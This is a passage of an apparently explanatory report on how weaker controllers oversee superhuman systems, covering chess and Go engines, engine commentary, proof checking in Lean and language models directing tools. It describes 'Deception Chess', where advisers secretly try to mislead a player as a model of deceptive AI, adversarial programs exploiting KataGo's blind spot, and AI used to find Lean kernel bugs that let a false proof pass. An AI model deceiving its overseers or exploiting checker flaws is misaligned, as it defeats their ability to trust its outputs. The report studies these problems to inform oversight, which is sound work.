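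Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. They represented each concept as a vector, a direction in the space of the network's activations, and proceeded in four steps:

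1. They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, so that any concept they found was probably one AlphaZero had learned late. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the activations after t moves of a preferred and a rejected line. They looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute entries for which v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every t. Such a vector has few non-zero entries and stands for something that AlphaZero's plan keeps increasing. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.
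2. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector, they collected more positions that satisfied the inequalities and took an early version of AlphaZero that found the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. It learned faster than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
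3. They tested whether the concept was new to people, by trying to reconstruct each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1% of those left.
4. Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a verbal explanation or told them which puzzles belonged together.

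| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives this a standard error of 0.12, but the results vary so much between concepts that it should be at least 0.3. The improvement is still unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's standard error suggests.

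The bigger problem is the lack of a control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may just have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves. They think grandmasters look for such moves anyway, which is plausible but untested. When teaching networks, they compared training on a concept with training on random positions. The same comparison with people would have shown whether the grandmasters learned these particular concepts, but it would have needed more than four participants.

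One puzzle shows how hard AlphaZero's ideas are to put into words. A grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then moved it back to e3. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This works only because the pawn move exposed Black's king; without that move, White would be lost. The researchers can explain this line, but they admit that it isn't clear what it has in common with other puzzles for the same concept. A grandmaster who worked on that concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, so it seems possible to learn part of a concept that nobody can define.

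A controller can't easily rely on this method during a game, because it required a research team, access to AlphaZero's internals and some of the world's best players, who still missed about half of the moves afterwards.

### Does a chess network look ahead?

The grandmasters saw which lines AlphaZero preferred, but not how its network arrived at them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated part of this process in another engine, Leela. They studied the network that proposes moves, without the full engine's search. It processes a position once and outputs a probability for every legal move. It might do this purely by recognising patterns, or it might work out what happens next.

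The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White must move a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

Leela keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could test this by replacing one square's activations with those from a slightly altered position. They then measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the destination of the third half-move (h4 in the example) was equivalent, on average, to cutting that probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing those for the most influential other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square itself, was equivalent to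 cutting it only to about 37%.

They also found a component that carries information from the third half-move's destination back to the first's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple model they trained on some of the activations predicted the third half-move with 92% accuracy.

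This is strong evidence because the researchers changed the computation and saw the choice change. But they picked positions that were hard to solve without looking ahead, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the behaviour varies a lot with the position. In some positions the network processes information up to seven moves ahead, and it seems to consider more than one line.

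Finding look-ahead in the network doesn't explain its final choice. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles, almost half ending in checkmate, that an earlier layer solved but the final output got wrong. When they repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead worked much as before. But the solution usually involved a sacrifice, and the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When they adjusted the activations to counter this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

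Someone who detected the look-ahead could correctly report that Leela's network had worked out the winning line and still be wrong about which move it would play. A second output of the network estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of these puzzles it rated the position after the right move above the position after the chosen one. A controller who thought of the right move could usually have found the error more easily by having the network score both positions, without knowing anything about its layers.

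### Putting the engine's analysis into words

Few chess players will inspect a network's activations, and most would prefer an explanation in ordinary language. Language models write fluently but play far worse than engines, so researchers combine the two. One way is to let the language model query an engine before it writes. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) proposes another, which is to extract concepts from a strong chess model and pass them to the language model.

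In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured how often the resulting commentary is wrong. They had language models explain 325 moves, split each explanation into small claims, and checked the claims with chess software. In one example, a model wrote that a move centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to enter along the e-file. Only the first claim was true, because the queen didn't attack b4 and a pawn blocked the file.

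For 125 of the moves, they also counted how many of the ideas in expert commentary the model mentioned. A third measure, scored from 0 to 100, tested whether the model could recognise a bad move. A score of 100 means that the model's commentary criticised every bad move and no good one. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the model alone and the second is for the model with access to Stockfish and other chess tools.

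| Model | False claims | Expert ideas covered | Recognising bad moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% → 9.2% | 44.6% → 44.0% | 12.5 → 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% → 13.4% | 45.3% → 58.3% | 22.2 → 93.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% → 6.7% | 58.2% → 48.2% | 25.4 → 64.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% → 14.6% | 30.1% → 53.2% | 23.9 → 83.9 |

(With tools, Gemini ran out of permitted tool calls and wrote nothing for about 30% of the moves, which lowered its last two scores.)

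The tools made every model more accurate. They also made the models much better at recognising bad moves, mainly because the models could now read Stockfish's evaluation. But even with the right facts, GPT-5.4 still failed to pick out the ones that mattered, and it mentioned no more of the experts' ideas than before.

The true error rates are probably higher. The judge was GPT-5.4 with chess tools. Four chess players checked its verdicts on 50 claims and agreed with 83–94% of its rejections but only 14–57% of its acceptances.

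It was still a better judge than a language model that grades the whole commentary at once, like the one from *Bridging the Gap*. Hebbar and colleagues gave that grader 451 commentaries in which at least half of the claims were false, and it rated a third of them at least 4 out of 5 for relevance. It rated 96.9% of the commentaries that GPT-5.4 wrote without tools that highly, and the percentage was the same for those that were mostly false. The grader was probably responding to fluency, and a weak player who can't check the claims may well do the same.

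Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a small language model directly to the activations of a Leela network. They trained the combined system, QUEEN, in rounds. In each round, QUEEN explained the position after each of three promising moves, and another language model merged the three explanations into one explanation of the original position. The researchers discarded merged explanations whose lines Stockfish judged worse than QUEEN's original ones, and trained QUEEN on the rest. After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating on the Lichess scale had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to a typical grandmaster's.

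QUEEN's moves are more reliable than its explanations. In 1,000 ordinary positions, its recommended move avoided a serious mistake 97% of the time, but the full line it gave in support was free of serious mistakes only 67% of the time. The language model GPT-5.6-Sol, a much weaker player, rated QUEEN's use of chess concepts at 2.76 out of 5 and its own at 3.61, though it may have scored itself too generously.

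QUEEN doesn't explain Leela's choices either. In positions with at least five good moves, it chose a different move from Leela 54% of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that QUEEN doesn't just copy Leela's move and invent a justification. That's fair, but it doesn't prove that QUEEN's stated reasons produced its own move. For a controller, QUEEN's explanations also come with weaker play than Leela's. Bhaskar and colleagues describe this gap in strength as a form of "verbalization debt".

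### Do explanations lead to better decisions?

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on three datasets where the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI's advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't increase that gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

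These effects can cancel. Suppose an AI answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and people accept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They are then right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of cases, which is better than the AI. If explanations raise acceptance to 93% for right answers and 52% for wrong ones, people are still right in 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 48% = 84% of cases. If explanations persuaded people to accept every answer, accuracy would fall to 80%.

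Earlier studies found that explanations helped, but Bansal and colleagues point out that the AI in those studies was more accurate than both people working alone and the human-AI teams. Anything that makes people accept more of such an AI's advice tends to improve their results, even an explanation with no useful content.

Explanations help people catch errors only if they are less convincing when the answer is wrong. A system that writes a case for whatever it recommends may argue just as convincingly for a wrong answer. Even if its wrong answers do come with weaker explanations, the controller of a very strong engine should seldom override it because of a poor explanation, since the engine rarely errs and most such doubts will be false alarms. But a poor explanation is a good reason to let the engine search longer or to have it examine an alternative.

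We don't know how well chess players can use explanations in this way. None of the 28 study families on language models in Ciancarini and Pareschi's survey measured whether a person and a model do better together than separately. Hebbar and colleagues didn't test their commentaries on the intended players. A useful experiment would show players an engine's recommendations, secretly replace some with plausible mistakes, and count how many mistakes the players accept with and without an explanation.

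### Deception Chess

An adviser may also give reasons in order to mislead. Volunteers tested this in "Deception Chess", a model of people relying on AI systems that might deceive them. A weak player faces a stronger opponent and gets advice from three people who are better at chess than the player. One adviser, chosen at random, tries to help, while the other two secretly try to make the player lose. They all argue in the same group chat, and the player chooses the moves.

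In the first game, the player had a US rating of roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers were rated roughly 1500 to 1600. The player beat a weak setting of the engine Komodo, rated perhaps 1200 to 1300. The Elo formula gives a player alone an expected score of only 0.09 against an opponent about 400 points stronger, so the advice probably helped.

But the player didn't work out whom to trust, and afterwards gave a 70% probability that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. The deceivers had mostly recommended good moves in the first half of the game to gain trust. On move 21, the honest adviser suggested an inferior queen move. A deceiver argued against it, and the player took the deceiver's advice and made the best move. Later, the honest adviser proposed a sacrifice to reach a simpler, winning ending, and everyone found it suspicious.

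In the second game, the player was new to chess, the advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com, and Komodo, with a nominal rating of 1400, won. The advisers could hardly discuss anything more than a move or two ahead, so they argued from general principles, and the honest one had trouble showing why his suggestions were better. The organiser worried that deceivers gain an advantage as the gap in skill widens. That is plausible, but this player also had trouble with chess notation, ran short of time and thought there was only one deceiver. We can't separate these explanations using two games with different players, and nobody played comparison games with three honest advisers or with none.

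The decisive mistake came on move 22, when a deceiver suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted it was a terrible blunder, but time was short and the player took the rook. White's queen then captured Black's. The player could have found this reply by checking what White could capture, without deciding which adviser to believe. The honest adviser's poor queen move in the first game was much harder to check, because its flaw only appeared several moves later.

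## How can a weaker controller catch a superhuman system's mistakes?

A controller who can't follow a system's reasoning may still know which situations cause it to make mistakes. The best-documented case comes from the board game Go. The Go program KataGo is far stronger than any professional, but people who know one trick have beaten it repeatedly.

### A blind spot in a Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It began with random moves and trained against early, weak versions of KataGo before stronger ones. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

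The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo made 4,096 search steps per move, enough to play much better than the best humans. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it made 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

The adversary wins by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, and then capturing the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, whereas a person would normally see the danger in time.

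One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several other leading Go programs.

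A known pattern like this works much like Meehl's broken leg for a controller. KataGo is almost always right in ordinary games, but its error rate is very high when somebody is attacking a ring. An amateur who overrides KataGo only in those positions would probably do better than one who never overrides it.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon won hardly any games. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 steps with a slightly different ring.

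Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they ran nine rounds of an arms race in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. Then they trained an adversary against each result. With 65,536 search steps per move for the defended program, the adversaries did as follows:

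| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Extra training on ring positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries it had trained against. The new adversaries mostly varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it, and people find all the variants about equally easy to handle. One adversary found a different flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. That adversary won 91% of its games at 512 steps, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

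When Tseng and colleagues finished this work in January 2025, the attackers were still ahead. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but in their arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. These results can't show how a 2026 version of KataGo would do against an adversary trained to beat it. Attack methods have also developed. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a fast method that doesn't need to train an adversary to find situations in which a program plays badly.

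### Finding a flaw and noticing one

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness before they did.

The flaw could easily go unnoticed. If it decides one ordinary game in 100,000, someone who studies 1,000 games has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Even someone who saw it might not recognise it, because they would probably use KataGo to find out what went wrong, and KataGo would evaluate the ring as safe until almost the last move.

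A targeted search makes the rare situation common because the adversary is rewarded for bringing it about. But the search needs a copy of the system that the adversary can play against without limit, and a clear sign that the system has failed, such as the final score in Go. The search against KataGo took about 2,200 days of computing on one graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The same search would be much harder to run on a system that gives business advice, because no rule determines afterwards whether the advice was wrong.

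Failing to find a flaw is weak evidence that a system is safe. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary against the version that came out of the nine rounds. It won 81% of games when that version used 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't help. Yet the adversary from the ninth round beat the same version in 42% of games even at 65,536 steps. Someone who had seen only the 4% result might have wrongly concluded that a few thousand steps made this version nearly safe.

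### When the score measures the wrong thing

When KataGo loses its rings of stones, it fails by its own measure of success. A system can also succeed by its own measure while the controller has a different goal.

The first adversary Wang and colleagues trained is a borderline case. It won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, it got no points for territory that contained even a few stray enemy stones. People normally remove such hopeless stones before counting, so most players would have thought KataGo had won. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

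*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) gives a clearer example from chess. Park collected 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within 0.10 of zero and that people often reached on the website Lichess. About nine million games from October 2025 passed through at least one of them. Park compared the results of these games with what the players' ratings predicted.

In a typical position, one side did better than predicted by about two points per hundred games. This difference is small, but it was not noise. When Park split the players into two separate groups, each position's results in one group predicted its results in the other, and games from June 2026 showed much the same pattern. In 71 of the positions, both groups showed a difference of at least five points in the same direction. In these games, five points is roughly equivalent to a 50-point rating lead. In the most lopsided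 positions, the difference was between 8 and 18 points.

Stockfish's evaluations of these positions were correct by its own standard. Leela, which Park used as a check, also scored 1,660 of the 1,661 as roughly equal. But some positions that are equal for engines seem to be harder for one side when people play them. In the positions with the larger differences, players on the worse side spent about 67% longer on their move than players on the better side.

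Preparation is another possible explanation, which Park's data can't rule out. The players on the better side may have chosen the opening because they had studied it, and that study may have made them fast and successful. If so, someone who copied the opening without studying it would gain little.

A controller preparing to play a person without an engine can still use such statistics to choose between moves that the engine scores as equal. The statistics are probably worthless against a correspondence player who uses engines, because most of them come from very fast games between people. The engine's scores are the same in both cases, and only the controller has information about which kind of opponent it will face.

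### What each check can miss

A controller who can't judge an output directly has several ways to check it:

| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper search | More computing time | Errors of evaluation that search doesn't expose |
| Second engine | An engine that makes different errors | Errors that both engines share |
| Endgame tables | A position with at most seven pieces | All larger positions, and how hard a position is for people |
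| Tests on known cases | Cases with trustworthy answers | Faults unlike any in the tests |
| Formal proof | An exact statement of what is to be proved | Anything the statement leaves out or gets wrong |

A deeper search is the easiest of these, and it often changes the answer. When Park had Stockfish examine the 1,661 positions to a depth of 36 half-moves instead of 28, the scores of 267 moved outside the 0.10 limit. But raising KataGo's search from 4,096 steps to 10 million multiplied the computation per move by about 2,400 and reduced the adversary's win rate only from 97% to 72%. Extra depth also helps little with a blockade like the one in Edwards's game against Cruzado Duenas. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat, includes 20 Go positions that its developers checked with repeated engine searches. They call this "finite-search validation, not a proof", and the same description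 fits any check of this kind.

A second engine is useful to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. Suppose two engines are each wrong in 2% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in one case out of 2,500. If the second engine repeats half of the first one's errors, both are wrong in at least one case out of 100. Go programs from several developers had the same weakness as KataGo, as did the program that Tseng and colleagues built on a different type of network. They suspect that the common cause is training by self-play, where a program only faces an opponent that chooses moves exactly as it does. If they are right, a good second engine would have to be trained in some other way. When two engines disagree, the controller still has to find out which is right.

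Endgame tables give the result of perfect play for every position they cover, though a person may still find a position listed as a draw very hard to hold.

Tests on known cases are easy to repeat and show whether a repair has worked, but they are weaker evidence that a system is safe. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, even if the tests resemble real cases. The defended versions of KataGo did very well against known attacks and badly against new ones. Once developers train a system on the test cases, its score on them is poor evidence of how it will do on other cases.

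Park found the lopsided chess positions by looking at the results of games between people. The deeper search and the second engine both missed them because they used the same goal as the original score. To detect a wrong objective, a controller needs a record of the outcomes that matter to people.

### A proof too long to read

Formal proof is the strongest check in the table because it can provide a certificate, which is evidence that comes with an output and lets a weaker party verify that output mechanically. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer, 83 × 97, by multiplying.

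In *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025) illustrate how hard it is for people to supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves. They imagine a mediocre mathematician overseeing an AI that claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed, in a novel way. Kim and colleagues conclude that people could not supervise the AI reliably, because they could not supply a correct proof to compare with the AI's.

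On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released such a proof, which he had found with Claude, the company's general AI model. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

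A fairly small program called the kernel can check a proof in Lean without anyone having to read it. The proof spells out every step, and the kernel checks that each one follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including code written by language models, as "untrusted search".

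A day later, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker took 28 minutes and another just over three, both on powerful computers. He also confirmed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without this check, an author could add the hypothesis itself as an axiom and prove it in one line.

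The strong system here was a general AI model, and the checker was a narrow program that could not have found any part of the proof. Kim and colleagues' example therefore turned out to be a task that people can oversee very well, at least for correctness. Kim and colleagues also worried that people could not foresee the risks of such an output. The Lean community guarded against a small risk of this kind. AI-written code could in principle damage the computer that compiles it, so the final checks used an exported copy of the proof that contained no program to run.

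### What people still have to check

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. People must check that the statement is the one they meant.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Xena blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard writes this in Lean using natural numbers, which looks right. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

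A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous than a false one, which does little harm because nobody will be able to prove it. For example, if someone accidentally listed a theorem's conclusion among its assumptions, Lean would accept a trivial proof, and the result would look like any other verified theorem.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement is short. It concerns every complex number s, and in ordinary notation it reads:

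if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½.

A mathematician can compare this formal statement with a textbook in a minute, though the definition of the zeta function needs checking too. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* well over a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

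Other theorems are much harder to check in this way. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The company Axiom has a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully. He also looked at 290 papers that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

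The checker can also have faults. In July 2026, somebody used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem, that Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report, according to Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which quotes them. The September release notes from Lean (2026) list three more such bugs, which people found by using AI to attack the kernel. An AI that searches hard for anything the checker will accept may find a bug before it finds a proof, so it matters that several checkers by different programmers accepted the Riemann proof. Two of those checkers also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

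People can verify the Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis without understanding it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. Its 22 November draft reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses but does not prove them, so the reader has to rely on the Lean code for those. A shorter Lean proof, with 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. The shorter version may be easier to learn from, but it is no more certain than the long one.

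### Advice without a certificate

A task can have a certificate only if it has an exact definition of a right answer and a machine can check the answer without waiting for real-world results. The certificate must also be short enough to use.

In chess, certificates are usually too long to be practical. To prove a forced checkmate, White needs only one move at each turn but must have an answer to every legal reply by Black. If Black has 30 replies each time, a mate in two takes 30 lines, a mate in five takes 810,000, and a mate in ten takes about 20 trillion, although many of these lines lead to the same positions. Nobody knows a certificate of practical length for the claim that castling is the best move in the Berlin Defence.

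Many optimizers can prove that their answer is allowed but not that it is the best. If a program plans a delivery van's route, the delivery company can easily check that the route visits every address and add up its length. Showing that no shorter route exists is much harder. For some problems, such as linear programming (finding the cheapest plan when all costs and limits are simple sums), a solver can also supply a short proof that no better plan exists. Even then, the proof applies only to the costs entered into the solver, which may differ from the real ones.

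Most strategic and practical advice has no certificate. Suppose a system recommends that a company enter a new market. The company can check the system's arithmetic and the laws it cites, but the recommendation also rests on guesses about customers and competitors, and nobody can formally prove that entering the market is a good decision. Even if the company takes the advice and makes a profit, it won't know whether another plan would have earned more.

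A controller can sometimes rely on the system's record instead. This works fairly well for sales forecasts, because a company makes thousands of them. A good record shows roughly how often to expect an error, though it doesn't verify the next forecast. For large strategic decisions, a record takes too long to build up. An adviser who is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions needs about 100 decisions to be distinguishable from a coin toss at two standard errors, and a company may face only one such decision a year.

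## What happens when the controller is a general AI model?

General AI models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini now direct narrower software, often without anyone checking each step. Like a person, such a model can choose the goal, steer the search and decide whether to use the result. It isn't always weaker than the program it works with. For example, Levent Alpöge and Claude found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean's small kernel only checked it. In chess, however, general models are still much weaker than engines.

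### How well do general models play chess?

Bhaskar and colleagues rated several general models playing without an engine by having each play 32 games against chess programs of known strength. On the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster has a blitz rating of 2730, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201, GPT-5.6 Sol 2071 and GPT-5.6 Luna 1822. In ordinary positions, 11% of Gemini's moves were serious mistakes, meaning they lowered the expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice.

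Newer models play better. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated 39 models by having them play each other. Gemini 4 Carbon's chess rating was 1648, GPT-6 Astra's 1437 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1315. The platform they play on gives them no tools, according to *Game Arena* (2026). The scale starts at zero for the weakest model, so these ratings can't be compared directly with human ones. But if Gemini 4 Carbon's 333-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro also held on Lichess, its rating there would be about 2530, close to a typical international master's.

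*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish a rating of 3652 from a list for engines, which uses yet another scale. Even if the different scales accounted for 500 points of the gap between Stockfish's rating and Gemini 4 Carbon's, Gemini 4 Carbon would score only about 3% against Stockfish.

A general model should hardly ever override a chess engine. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced five of Stockfish's moves with its own in each game. If it made serious mistakes in those positions as often as it does elsewhere, at least one of the five moves would be a serious mistake in about 44% of games.

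Some models are too weak to choose well even from an engine's list of moves. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), models picked their moves from a sample of Stockfish's top 20. GPT-OSS 120B and a program that picked at random both typically finished ten pawns behind, the lowest possible score, against a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 1320. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed about level over 20 games against a version limited to 2200.

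### From a request to an answer

Suppose a hospital asks a general model for the cheapest night roster with at least two nurses on duty every night. The model can't reliably search through all the possible rosters, but a solver can. They work in a loop:

1. The model turns the request into a formal problem. It defines variables for who works on which night, a cost to minimise, and conditions such as "nurses on duty each night ≥ 2".
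2. It sends the problem to the solver as a text command. A surrounding program, which engineers call a harness, runs the command.
3. The harness passes the solver's output back to the model as text, either a roster with its cost or an error message.
4. The model accepts the roster, or it changes the problem and calls the solver again.

The model sends a chess engine a position and gets back moves and scores. It sends a prover a formal statement and gets back a proof or a report of failure.

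If the model writes "≤ 2" instead of "≥ 2", the cheapest roster has nobody on duty, and anyone would notice. If it omits the rule that nurses may not work the morning after a night shift, the solver returns a roster that looks normal. The solver may prove that no cheaper roster exists, but the proof applies only to the problem without that rule. The model can also state the problem correctly and then reject a good result or accept a faulty one.

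### When the model proposes and a program judges

Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that hybrid systems differ in where and when their parts combine. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), a general model generates solutions and a fixed program evaluates them.

One of FunSearch's results is about a larger version of the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, and each feature takes one of three values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. The largest collection of cards without a set has 20 cards. With eight features there are 6,561 cards. The largest collection without a set that mathematicians had found for that version had 496 cards, and FunSearch found one with 512.

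The language model chose these cards indirectly, by writing short programs that rank all the cards. A fixed program then went through each ranking and added every card that didn't complete a set. Each ranking program's score was the size of the resulting collection. FunSearch put the best programs back into the model's instructions, and the model wrote new variations. The result is easy to check, because any two cards have exactly one third card that completes a set. A computer only has to go through the collection's 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third card is never in the collection.

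AlphaEvolve applies the same idea to longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method needs 64, and the best earlier method of this kind, from 1969, needs 49.

In both systems, the general model makes proposals and a separate program scores them, much as a chess player might suggest moves for an engine to score. The model can make thousands of bad proposals without doing harm, and it doesn't have to know which ones are good. But this requires a program that can score any proposal, and people have to choose what that program measures. If the program has a flaw, a search through so many proposals may well turn up one that scores highly because of it.

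### A language model in charge of a chess engine

Most experiments in which a language model directs a tool use ordinary ones such as databases and calculators, and few use a tool that is better than any person at its task. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) connected the language model Qwen3 to the network of the engine Leela, which plays at or near superhuman strength even without search. Qwen3 could look up the legal moves, try out a move, and ask Leela for its top moves in any position, with a probability and a score for each.

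The model was scored on predicting which move a person would play, judging how difficult or interesting a puzzle is, and writing commentary, but not on winning games. The researchers trained one version that received only Leela's text replies, and another that also received activations from inside Leela's network.

| Version of Qwen3 | Human moves predicted | Puzzle difficulty (correlation) | Puzzle interest (correlation) | Commentary score |
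|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without Leela | 34% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Untrained, with Leela's text | 39% | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Trained, with Leela's text | 45% | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Trained, with text and activations | 53% | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The trained text-only version adopted Leela's first choice 62% to 76% of the time, whatever the task. That is a poor way to predict human moves, since people often don't play the best one. On that task, the version with activations most often consulted Leela and then chose a different move (48% of the time). When it wrote commentary, it most often played out hypothetical moves and compared the resulting positions.

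Harini and colleagues think the text-only version falls behind because Leela's knowledge doesn't fit into a short text. A longer reply covering every legal move might narrow the gap. The results show that a model can learn to override a much stronger engine when the engine's goal differs from the model's, but not whether the model could improve on Leela's moves when both have the goal of winning.

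### Rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones

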